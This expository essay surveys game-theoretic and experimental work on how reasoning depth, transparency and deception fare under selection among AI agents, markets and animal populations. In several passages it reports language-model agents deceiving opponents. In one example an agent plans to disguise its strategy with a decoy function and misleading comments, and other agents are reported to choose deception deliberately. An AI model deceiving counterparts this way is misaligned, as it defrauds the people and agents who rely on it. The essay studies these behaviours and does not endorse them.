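Agents could show how they reason by publishing the program that will act for them. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, in which programs can read each other's code and no player would gain by submitting a different program. For example, a program might cooperate only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but changing a variable name in one copy would make both defect.

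*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts attempts to find a more robust approach. In a 2013 tournament, programs could analyse each other's code in any way, but the three best performers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. A program can instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution was to give each program a small chance of acting without simulating anything, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

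Language models make such games more practical because they can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced every identifier with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Weaker models did worse, so publishing code reveals more to some readers than to others.

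The researchers then had agents write programs for two games, using the model Kimi K2 with three prompts. Selfish agents were to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were to do so without deceiving or harming their opponent, while still defending themselves. Deceptive agents were told they could mislead their opponent, including by how they wrote their code. Each pair met ten times, and before each meeting both agents could study the other's previous program and rewrite their own. During play, each program also had access to its opponent's current code.

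The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores as payoffs in the replicator dynamics.

| Game | Which type prevails |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Selfish agents take over from every starting mixture |
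| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | A cooperative population and a deceptive population are both stable; the outcome depends on the starting shares |

Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only type that often wrote code to mislead them, according to a language model that judged the programs. But they did not score much higher than their opponents. The replicator analysis compares the three prompts, not particular tricks, so the stability of a deceptive population doesn't show that the misleading code worked.

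The study also does not test whether selection favours depth, since all three types used the same model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten meetings, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex for most of the series. In both games, programs used the opponent's code most in the first meeting and relied more on past behaviour later.

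One deceptive agent's plan resembled the disguised foresight in Heller's model. In the Coin Game, it worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making its own program look greedy too by adding a decoy function that did nothing and comments describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". Predicting the opponent takes one step of reasoning, and hiding the prediction takes another, because the agent has to consider what the opponent will conclude from the code.

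Little of the disguise reached the finished program, which contained neither the decoy nor any comments, which the coding instructions prohibited. The program also appears to mix up the two players' coins when predicting the opponent's move. The agent clearly planned to deceive, but this case gives little evidence that the plan helped it win.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's. Each additional unit is worth less than the last, so the recipient gains about five times as much from a share as the dictator loses by giving it.

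"Mirror", which shares only if the recipient would share with it, was the best of nine strategies. "Generous", which always shares, came second to last, and "Selfish", which always takes, came last. Under strong selection, about 80% of starting mixtures led to an even split among Mirror and two other conditional sharers. In the rest, Generous survived with help from a strategy that takes from anyone who would take from Generous.

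Mirror takes only a few lines of text to write, but applying it can require deep reasoning. When two Mirror players meet, each shares only if the other would, so their rules allow either both sharing or both taking. The language model chose sharing. Because it did the nested reasoning for everyone, strategies did well if others could easily recognise them as cooperative, whether or not their owners could reason deeply.

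The strategies in this tournament were also binding. The language model applied the same text that other players saw, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another. Glass notes that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works.

### When being seen only hurts

In a zero-sum game, only an agent that plays the equilibrium can safely reveal the odds with which it chooses each action. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated betting games to measure how much other agents stand to lose by revealing theirs. Language models played against fixed programs, with and without a description of each program's strategy. The description improved the models' margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game.

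For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, so they scored models on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to 1.01. (Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.) Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, scored 0.53 either way. A readable strategy is therefore most dangerous to its owner when the opponent can find the best response. Agents in a market of strong models have a reason to hide their reasoning whenever one side's gain is the other's loss.

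### What a prompt, a name or a track record reveals

Most AI agents don't publish a binding program. Others may still see an agent's prompt, model name or a record of its past behaviour, but each is weaker evidence than the code that will run.

An agent's owner can display one prompt and use another. Even a genuine prompt leaves much uncertain about how the agent will play, because models can respond to the same situation in opposite ways. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in five games, including Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 chose the aggressive action in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never chose it. Knowing only that an opponent uses Granite would therefore be little help in predicting its play.

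If opponents knew they faced the 8-billion version, they would do best to give way, so the model would benefit from being predictable, much as a one-step agent does in Heller's model. In the experiment, opponents didn't know which model they faced. The 8-billion version scored lowest of the ten models in Chicken, at 69.6 out of 100, and the 3-billion version scored highest, at 87.5.

Mammadli and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing which model to send into a game. An idealised method was given the opponent's model and every available model's performance against it, while the other method learned by trial and error without being told the opponent. The idealised method scored 10 points higher in Stag Hunt, where both sides gain by coordinating, but less than 4 points higher in each of the other four games. Both methods also took the cost of using each model into account, so these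 differences are only a rough measure of the benefit of knowing the opponent.

A model's name can also be false. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes how some "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, substitute other models without telling customers. Tests based on a model's answers can expose some substitutes, but a close enough imitation may pass.

A track record is harder to fake than a label because an agent has to behave the right way to build one. Language-model agents try to learn from such records. According to *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), when models explained their moves in repeated games, they usually included some hypothesis about the opponent based on its earlier moves. However, the two language models that classified these explanations applied different standards for what counts as modelling an opponent.

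In Heller's game, a three-step agent would have to cooperate in the second-last round to build a one-step agent's record, losing 1 point each time. That would be worthwhile if the record later helped it exploit someone in a game with much higher stakes. A one-step agent can't fake a three-step agent's record so easily, because it doesn't know when the end is near. Signs of long foresight are therefore more trustworthy than signs of short-sightedness, although visibly short-sighted agents win the extra cooperation. Even a genuine record may no longer apply if the agent's owner has since changed the model or the prompt, unless an identity or reputation system tracks such changes.

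## When deceiving less sophisticated agents is stable

An agent can also mislead others about what it wants. By pretending to be a cooperator, it can easily exploit a partner who would cooperate with one. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled a population in which agents' preferences evolve together with their ability to disguise them. They found that in most games, no stable population contains successful deceivers. Either everyone settles on the outcome that is best for the group, at the lowest level of sophistication, or the population never settles.

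### Preferences and a costly level

In this model, an agent's type consists of its preferences and its cognitive level. Preferences can differ from fitness. For example, an agent may like cooperating with cooperators even though defecting would give it higher fitness. A level 1 agent loses no fitness to cognition, and the loss grows with each further level.

When agents of different levels meet, the higher-level agent deceives the lower-level one with some probability. If it succeeds, it sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. The victim then chooses its best response to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium based on them. A purely selfish agent is safe from deception in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it prefers to defect whatever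 it expects its opponent to do.

Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the highest possible combined payoff before deductions for their levels. In a generic game, no two outcomes give a player the same payoff or the pair the same total. A game with randomly drawn payoffs is almost certain to be generic.

### The secret handshake

Heller and Mohlin's first main result is that in a stable population playing a generic game, every encounter has the efficient outcome. The proof builds on Robson's 1990 "secret handshake" argument.

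In Mohlin's hunting game, players at every level above 0 caught hares worth 3, although hunting stag together would have earned each of them 4. Suppose a few newcomers reason no more deeply than these residents but can recognise each other by their preferences. They hunt hare with the residents and stag with each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they earn 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 3.01 on average, while residents earn 3, so the newcomers spread.

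A deceiver could fake the handshake, so the proof starts with the highest level of sophistication in the population. No one in the population can deceive newcomers at that level, so the newcomers can safely play efficiently with each other. They would displace the residents at that level unless those residents already played efficiently with each other. The proof then applies a similar argument to the lower levels.

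That leaves mixtures in which deceivers cooperate with each other but exploit naive agents. Suppose agents play a single round of Heller's Prisoner's Dilemma, where both get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner gets 0. Deceivers always fool naive agents but lose 3 points for their higher level of reasoning. When half the population are deceivers, both types average 2.5. If the deceivers' share rises to 60%, they average 2.4 and naive agents 2.0, so deceivers keep spreading. If it falls to 40%, they average 2.6 and naive agents 3.0, so deceivers keep declining. Before the 3-point deduction, two agents of the same type get 10 between them, while a deceiver and its victim get only 6. Each type therefore gains an advantage as it becomes more common, so the mixture can't last.

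### The effective cost of deception

An efficient outcome may still be unstable, because a more sophisticated newcomer might profit from exploiting the residents. Heller and Mohlin compare two numbers. The deviation gain *g* is the most that a player can gain by acting differently when everyone else plays the efficient action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 6 − 5 = 1. The effective cost of deception is

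$$c = \min_{n \ge 2} \frac{k_n}{q(n,1)},$$

where $k_n$ is the cost of level *n* and $q(n,1)$ is the probability that it deceives an agent at level 1. The second main result is that the efficient outcome is stable exactly when *g* is no greater than *c*.

Consider a level-2 newcomer among level-1 cooperators. It gets 6 when it deceives its partner; otherwise it cooperates and gets 5. Suppose level-2 reasoning costs 0.3. If the newcomer deceives its partners 20% of the time, it averages 5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 4.9, less than the residents' 5. The effective cost is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is above the deviation gain of 1, so cooperation holds. If it deceives them 60% of the time, it averages 5.3. The effective cost is then only 0.5, and cooperation fails. Cooperation fails whenever the success rate is above 30%.

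These figures assume that no other level has a lower ratio. Suppose level 2 succeeds only 20% of the time, but level 3 succeeds 80% of the time and has 0.7 deducted from its payoff. Level 3's ratio is 0.875, so a level-3 newcomer earns 5.1 and can invade. A population that has resisted every slightly better deceiver may therefore still be vulnerable to a much better one. In the Traveler's Dilemma, by contrast, a newcomer two steps ahead of the residents did worse than they did.

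The stability result also requires a punishment action, which keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is defection, which limits the opponent to a payoff of 1. A seller could punish a rival by cutting its price to zero, and a negotiator could punish a counterpart by insisting on the whole surplus. The residents in Heller and Mohlin's proof cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and punish the rest. Open defectors therefore do badly, and the only threat comes from defectors who pass as cooperators.

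In the stable population, everyone is at level 1. When all agents take the same action, reasoning at a higher level reduces an agent's fitness and brings no benefit, so selection removes agents above level 1, and deception disappears with them.

### When nothing is stable

If the deviation gain exceeds the effective cost, a generic game has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin leave this case to future research, but they conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly all agents are naive and cooperative and periods when agents of several levels coexist and play inefficiently.

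With a success rate of 60%, for example, deceivers that cooperate with each other would completely displace naive cooperators. Each would then earn only 4.7, because the extra level of reasoning would still reduce their payoff but no longer help them. If they didn't punish defection, plain defectors could displace them, and newcomers with a secret handshake could later restore cooperation.

A population could thus be full of deceivers much of the time, even though cooperation is the only outcome that could be stable. The theorems identify which outcomes could be stable, but not how long a population takes to reach one or what happens on the way.

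### How much the assumptions matter

Heller and Mohlin use a single scale for deceiving others and resisting deception, arguing that both depend on theory of mind. Their main result still holds if lower levels occasionally deceive higher ones, provided this is rare enough. Letting agents improve at detection alone would be a bigger change. Suppose that deceivers fool naive cooperators 60% of the time, and that an agent can reduce this to 20% by giving up 0.1 of its payoff per meeting. Each successful deception reduces the victim's payoff from 5 to 0, so the skill saves an average of 2 per meeting with a deceiver. It is worth having only when more than 5% of the population are deceivers. In an honest population it would disappear, leaving everyone vulnerable to the next deceiver.

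The result is more sensitive to the assumption that agents read each other perfectly whenever there is no deception. Heller and Mohlin also tried a version in which each agent sees its partner's type with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. If *p* is below 1, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never stable, however much deception costs.

Cooperation is hard to sustain whether or not cooperators tolerate a small risk of defection. If they do, a newcomer can exploit them by defecting occasionally. If they don't, they defect against any partner they can't read as soon as a few defectors are around, and other cooperators expect this and defect too. Cooperation was stable at intermediate observability in Heller's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents there could respond to a defection in later rounds. Efficient outcomes that are also Nash equilibria, such as hunting stag together,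 remain stable at any *p*.

The model also makes deception unrealistically powerful, since victims believe whatever the deceiver wants, even a plan that no agent ever carries out. Heller and Mohlin expect their stable populations to remain stable if deception is weaker. They justify the victims' failure to learn by supposing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody sees enough examples of any one story to judge it. This assumption fits poorly when the same promise is copied word for word into thousands of prompts, but a language model could write a new story for every client.

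### Where deceivers and victims coexist

Zero-sum games are an exception to the first main result. They aren't generic, because every outcome has the same total payoff and so counts as efficient. Heller and Mohlin give an example in Rock-Paper-Scissors, inspired by Conlisk's tricksters, in which a level-2 agent always tricks a level-1 agent into playing Rock and then plays Paper. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and agents of the same level break even. If being at level 2 reduces an agent's payoff by 1 and being at level 3 reduces it by more than 2, levels 1 and 2 earn the same whatever their shares of the population. With 10% of agents at level 1 and the rest at level 2, both levels average −0.9, close to the worst result in the game.

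This coexistence depends on the totals being exactly equal. If the payoffs changed slightly, making the game generic, only an efficient outcome could be stable. In such an outcome, both players would choose the same action, and either could gain about 1 by switching to the action that beats it, so it would be stable only if the effective cost of deception were at least about 1. But such a small change in payoffs should barely affect selection in the short run, so deceivers and victims might still coexist for a long time before the population drifted away.

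Deceivers and victims can also coexist when agents' preferences depend on whom they meet. In one version of Hawk-Dove, agents play Dove with their own kind and Hawk with everyone else, but a higher-level agent can always trick a lower-level one into playing Dove. Suppose two Doves get 1 each, two Hawks get 0, and a Hawk gets 1.8 from a Dove, who gets 0.6. If reasoning at level 2 reduces an agent's payoff by 0.6 and reasoning at level 3 reduces it by 1.3, the population settles at half level 1 and half level 2. Every agent then has an average net payoff of 0.8, compared with 1 if all agents were naive Doves. The mixture is stable because a Hawk and a Dove together get 2.4, more than the 2 that two Doves get. Heller and Mohlin prove that no mixture of this kind is stable when exploitation lowers the pair's total payoff.

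### Lies that some listeners see through

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) considers lies to an audience that may include both naive and rational listeners. Its main example is D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. If both sides were fully rational, the enemy would ignore a costless message. But lying makes sense once some players have limited rationality. In some cases, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves, and in other cases their behavior protects everyone from exploitation.

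A simplified version, with payoffs from the slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, shows how selection might affect the two groups. The table gives the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans get the negative of each.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Without messages, the Germans' equilibrium strategy is to defend Calais 60% of the time, and the Allies earn 0.2 on average. Now suppose the Allies announce a target. Some defenders believe the announcement, and the rest know the Allies' strategy. If 60% are believers, the Allies do best to announce Normandy and attack Calais. They gain 2 against believers and lose 1 against informed defenders, for an average of 0.8. (The real Allies did the reverse. That would make sense if most attackers simply went for Calais, the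 better target, so that informed defenders guarded it.)

Believers lose 2 each time here, while informed defenders win 1, so selection reduces the believers' share. This stops once their share falls below 40%, because informed defenders can then offset the believers' mistakes so that 60% of all defenders guard Calais whatever the Allies announce. Lying no longer helps the Allies, and both kinds of defender lose an average of 0.2. If staying informed slightly lowers a defender's payoff, believers do slightly better than informed defenders below 40%, and their share settles at about that level. Credulous agents therefore remain in the population because deeper reasoners make lying unprofitable.

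### Manipulation without a model of the victim

Some deceivers succeed without representing anyone's beliefs. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) simulated a game in which a "reactor" decides how much effort *x* to make for an "actor". When the actor is present, the actor gets *x* and the reactor gets $x - x^2$, so the reactor's best effort is 0.5. For example, the reactor could be a female bird deciding how much to invest in breeding when a male is in the territory.

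Actors differed only in their appearance, and each reactor had a separate response to each appearance. The populations contained 100 actors and 100 reactors, and 1% of each new generation were mutants. With one possible appearance, the effort stayed at about 0.5. With two or more, there was no stable state, and reactors made too much effort. The excess grew with the number of appearances.

This happened because selection acts only on responses to appearances in use, while the other responses change at random. If the responses to nine unused appearances have drifted to random values between 0 and 1, the highest will be about 0.9 on average. An actor that happens to adopt that appearance gets 0.9 instead of 0.5, while the reactor's payoff drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The new appearance spreads, reactors evolve a weaker response to it, and another appearance replaces it. Mutant responses averaged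 0.5, the best effort for reactors, so the excess effort must have come from selection among actors.

Enquist and colleagues then gave the reactors small neural networks, which respond to new appearances partly on the basis of familiar ones. This reduced the manipulation but didn't end it. Actors became better at manipulating reactors when only the actors could evolve, and reactors reached the best effort when only the reactors could. Similarly, in an experiment on fruit flies, after 30 to 40 generations in which only the males could evolve, they were better at mating with females that had already mated, and more of the females died. A client that keeps using the same language model while suppliers' prompts keep changing is in the same position as those females, because only the other side is adapting.

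Networks with more receptors were, on average, easier to manipulate, because they could perceive more kinds of signal. This is evidence against measuring the ability to deceive and the ability to resist deception on one scale, at least for simple networks. A client's agent that can read contracts, images and long conversations understands more than a simpler agent, but it also gives a deceptive supplier more ways to manipulate it.

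Enquist and colleagues list three conditions for manipulation. Players must have many possible strategies, including new ones. They must react to what others do, and their interests must conflict. Bidding for contracts meets all three conditions, as do the relationships between anglerfish and the prey they lure, and between cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks.

### Cooperation as an opportunity for cheats

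Cooperators, unlike predators and prey, depend on trust. McNally and Jackson (2013) argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that this makes cooperation itself a cause of deception. Once agents cooperate only with those who seem cooperative, a cheat benefits from hiding its cheating.

In their model, cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner *b*. Honest defectors never cooperate. Tactical deceivers don't either, but they pay *d* to hide it. Conditional cooperators try to help only cooperators. By mistake, they help honest defectors in a fraction *s* of encounters, and they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*. Deceivers can invade a population of conditional cooperators when

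$$b\,(q + s - qs) - d > b - c.$$

With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, *q* must be above two thirds. But deceivers don't last once they have displaced the cooperators. With nobody left to deceive, each earns −0.1, so honest defectors, who earn 0, take over.

Deceivers persist only if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators learn to recognise it. If *q* equals the share of the population who are not deceivers, the example settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both types then earn 0.35, whereas agents in a population of only cooperators earn 1, and an honest defector who joins the mixture earns 0.15. The deceivers don't need to reason for this to happen, since each has a fixed strategy and only the victims learn.

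McNally and Jackson tested the idea on 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping care for others' young. More cooperative species had more reports of tactical deception, after they accounted for evolutionary relatedness, brain measurements and how much scientists had studied each species. Each additional point went with roughly twice as many reports. The relative size of the neocortex, a brain region associated with complex thought, had no significant effect, although an earlier study had linked it to deception.

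This is weak evidence that cooperation matters more than cognitive capacity. With so few species, the analysis could easily have missed an effect of brain size. The reports are almost all anecdotes, and they don't establish that the animals understood what others believed. Observers may also notice more deception in species whose social lives they find interesting. McNally and Jackson think deliberate deception is probably very rare outside humans.

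### What a deceiver has to know

The effective cost of deception doesn't depend on how a deceiver works, so it could apply to a copied lie as well as to deep reasoning. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent can imitate a cooperator at a cost of 0.01 and fools 5% of its partners. Its effective cost is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, well below the deviation gain of 1. If the agent knows when it has failed and cooperates in those cases, as the formula assumes, it averages 5.04 and can invade. An imitator that can't tell when it has failed always defects. It gets 6 from 5% of its partners and 1 from the rest, which averages 1.24 after subtracting the cost of imitation. It would have to fool just over 80% of its partners to do better than the cooperators.

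Modeling the victim helps a deceiver most when victims punish failed attempts. It also helps when victims keep adapting, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors or the D-Day game, where any fixed lie soon becomes predictable. Mimicry is enough when a failed attempt does the deceiver little harm and some victims still respond. In the simulations of Enquist and colleagues, for example, an actor whose new appearance doesn't work loses only some of the reactor's effort.

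Language-model agents may be able to deceive in either way. They can repeat a copied claim, and Ying and colleagues found in their agents' written reflections that they can also choose deception deliberately. Which way works better depends partly on the clients. A supplier that needs four weeks loses little by promising two if an honest offer would have lost the contract anyway. But if clients shared a record of false promises and rejected later bids from anyone on it, the supplier would have to judge which clients would believe the promise and which would check.

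## Markets and shared resources

Drivers on a crowded road, like traders in a market, have to predict what a whole population will do, which depends partly on what its members predict. If a traffic report names the quieter of two roads and every driver follows it, that road fills up and the report proves wrong. A driver who foresees this does better on the other road, unless most of the others foresee it too. As in Hawk-Dove, an extra step of reasoning helps most when few agents take it.

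### A forecast that pays only in unstable markets

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models traders who choose between forecasting methods according to recent profits. In its main example, as set out in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005), farmers decide how much to grow one season before they sell. If they expect a high price, they grow more, which lowers the price at harvest. They can assume for free that the next price will equal the last one, or pay for a forecast that is always right. To be right, that forecast must account for how many farmers use each method and what they all expect.

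The accurate forecast raises a farmer's profit by

$$G = \frac{s}{2}\,(p_t - p_{t-1})^2,$$

where $p_t$ is this season's price, $p_{t-1}$ is last season's, and *s* measures how strongly supply responds to the expected price. When prices are steady, the free forecast is right too, so the accurate one brings no benefit and the free one spreads.

That can make the market unstable. Hommes sets *s* at 1.35, the matching figure for demand at 0.5, and the cost of the accurate forecast at 1. If everyone uses the free forecast, each season's price is 2.7 times as far from equilibrium as the last, and on the opposite side.

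| Season | Price relative to equilibrium | Extra profit from the accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | – |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | +0.36 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.98 | 1.23 |

In season 4, the accurate forecast would have earned a farmer more than it cost. If farmers always switch to the method that did better last season, they all buy the forecast, and the price returns to equilibrium. The forecast's benefit then falls to 0.65, so they all stop buying it, and the next small shock restarts the process.

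In the full model, farmers respond less abruptly. The share who pay is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(G-C)})$, where *C* is the forecast's cost and β measures how sharply farmers respond to profits. With the numbers above, small disturbances die out only if at least 31% of farmers use the accurate forecast. When prices are steady and β is 5, fewer than 1% do. In Hommes's simulation at this setting, prices are chaotic and the accurate forecast repeatedly gains and loses users. With the same β, prices would settle if the forecast cost less than about 0.16.

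One objection to this rule is that some farmers pay for a forecast even in a steady market, where it doesn't help them. *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch and McGough, 2006) replaces the rule with a version of the replicator dynamics, under which no one uses the costly forecast when the market is steady. The forecast still didn't disappear, because the market didn't stay steady. Earlier work needed random shocks to get this result, but this model does not need them.

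The accurate forecast Brock and Hommes describe differs from one more step of reasoning because it accounts for how its own users affect the price. It is like Mohlin's type that knows exactly how the population plays. In season 1 of the example, a farmer who knows that all the others use the free forecast can correctly predict a price 0.14 below equilibrium. But if every farmer makes that prediction, they all grow less and the price ends up 0.36 above equilibrium. Each further step that everyone takes multiplies the error by another 2.7.

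### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

Farmers in this model change their methods, but a market can also select among traders who never change theirs, because those who predict badly lose money to those who predict well. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this would drive irrational traders out of the market.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives a simple law for such a market. Suppose traders *n* and *m* divide their wealth among bets on every possible outcome, with shares $\alpha^n_s$ and $\alpha^m_s$ on outcome *s*. If *s* happens, the ratio of their wealth *w* changes to

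$$\frac{w^n_{t+1}}{w^m_{t+1}} = \frac{w^n_t}{w^m_t}\cdot\frac{\alpha^n_s}{\alpha^m_s}.$$

Suppose it rains on 60% of days. Each day, one trader bets 60% of its wealth on rain and the rest on no rain, while another splits its wealth equally between the two. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 1.2 on each wet day and by 0.8 on each dry day. If they start with equal wealth and 60 of the next 100 days are wet, the first trader ends up with 88% of their combined wealth, and in the long run it gets nearly all of it.

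*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved a more general result for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every outcome that matters. Survival there depends only on traders' beliefs and patience. Among equally patient traders who learn from evidence, those with fewer unknowns to estimate have the advantage, as long as the truth is among the possibilities they consider. (Having more to estimate similarly handicapped the 4-ToM agents, which had to tell more kinds of opponent apart.) *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) likewise found that, among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, accurate predictors prosper most.

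Each condition matters. In the rain example, accuracy is worth about 2% of wealth a day. If the accurate trader spent 3% a day on computing power and the other spent nothing, the accurate one would eventually hold almost none of the wealth. A trader who knows the odds can still bet badly, for example by putting everything on rain and losing it all on the first dry day. Blume and Easley found that the argument can also fail in incomplete markets.

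Later work weakened the general theorems. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gave a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's conditions for a trader to lose everything, and Blume and Easley showed that traders can meet the known conditions for survival and still not survive. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes markets in which lucky traders grow richer than smart ones. In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders survive depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's payoffs, and on the difference in costs between the two groups.

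Even where the argument works, it supports the claim that selection favors accuracy, not depth. The better trader in the rain example only has to know how often it rains. It doesn't need to know what the other trader believes, because both pay the same prices.

Selecting the most accurate trader can also make the market less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that the errors of traders with opposite biases cancel out until selection removes those traders. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, and three equally rich traders estimate it at 50%, 58% and 70%. The market price reflects their average, 59.3%. The second trader is the most accurate and eventually owns everything, which moves the price to 58%.

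### El Farol and the minority game

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar called El Farol that people enjoy only when it isn't too full. Everyone decides at the same time whether to go. No forecasting method can be right if everyone uses it, because if they all predict a quiet night, they all go, and if they all predict a crowd, the bar is empty.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) recounts how the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this problem into the minority game, in which agents win by making the less popular choice. Simple agents in that game can keep attendance near capacity as long as their strategies differ. Other work found that reinforcement learners split into those that always attend and those that never do.

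Similar agents do worse because their mistakes coincide. If *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

If 100 agents each attend 60% of the time and choose independently, attendance typically varies by about 5 agents. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices raises that to 16. Copying one successful agent many times can easily produce such a correlation.

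### Fifty drivers and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested what happens when identical language-model agents all take the same extra step. Fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two roads for 60 rounds. Each road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own last five trips, and most groups also received a daily message.

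| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 |
| Which road was less crowded, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 |

The warning invited agents to think about how others would react to the tip. About 96% of them then avoided the quieter road and crowded onto the other one. An agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26, but few did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

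The same step helped when only some agents took it. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone received travel times, 65 when five agents received the warning instead, and 95 when all of them did. About 70% of agents who see travel times choose the road that was quieter yesterday, so that road takes 76 minutes and the other takes 44. The first agents to anticipate this would save about half an hour. Once everyone anticipates it, an agent that chooses yesterday's quieter road does best. Selection between these two responses would therefore favour a mixture, with roughly 30% of agents taking the extra step.

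Letting the model reason longer gave mixed results. Warned groups of GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning on, down from 92 in comparable runs with it off. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged 92 minutes at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Its explanations mentioned other drivers' reactions in 88% of the decisions that the researchers analysed, so it seems to have considered those reactions without needing the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged this. The warning also added time for models from Anthropic and Google, but only 3 to 5 minutes.

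Groups of 20 people who received the warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the tip, while others consistently avoided it. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

### What the study of seven small models shows

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a resource with room for one to six of them. The system overloads when requests exceed capacity. Johnson compared five levels of "sophistication". At level 1, identical agents request access at random. Level 2 adds learning, level 3 uses different models without learning, level 4 combines the two, and level 5 also lets agents form groups.

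When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 caused the fewest overloads. Above that, levels 4 and 5 caused the fewest, with almost none. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

None of these levels measures reasoning depth, because no agent represented what another one believed. The models had at most 410 million parameters and only continued a string of digits showing how many agents had requested access in recent rounds. Code outside the agent turned this forecast into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. "Followers" requested access with that probability, and "anti-followers" did the opposite.

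The comparison also gives level 1 an advantage. Its agents request access with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so average demand matches capacity. Agents at the other levels never learn the capacity, although the outside code uses it. Agents at levels 4 and 5 start out evenly spread between following and opposing the forecast, so about half of the seven request access whatever the capacity is, much as if each had flipped a fair coin.

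| Capacity | Overloads at level 1 | Overloads with seven fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

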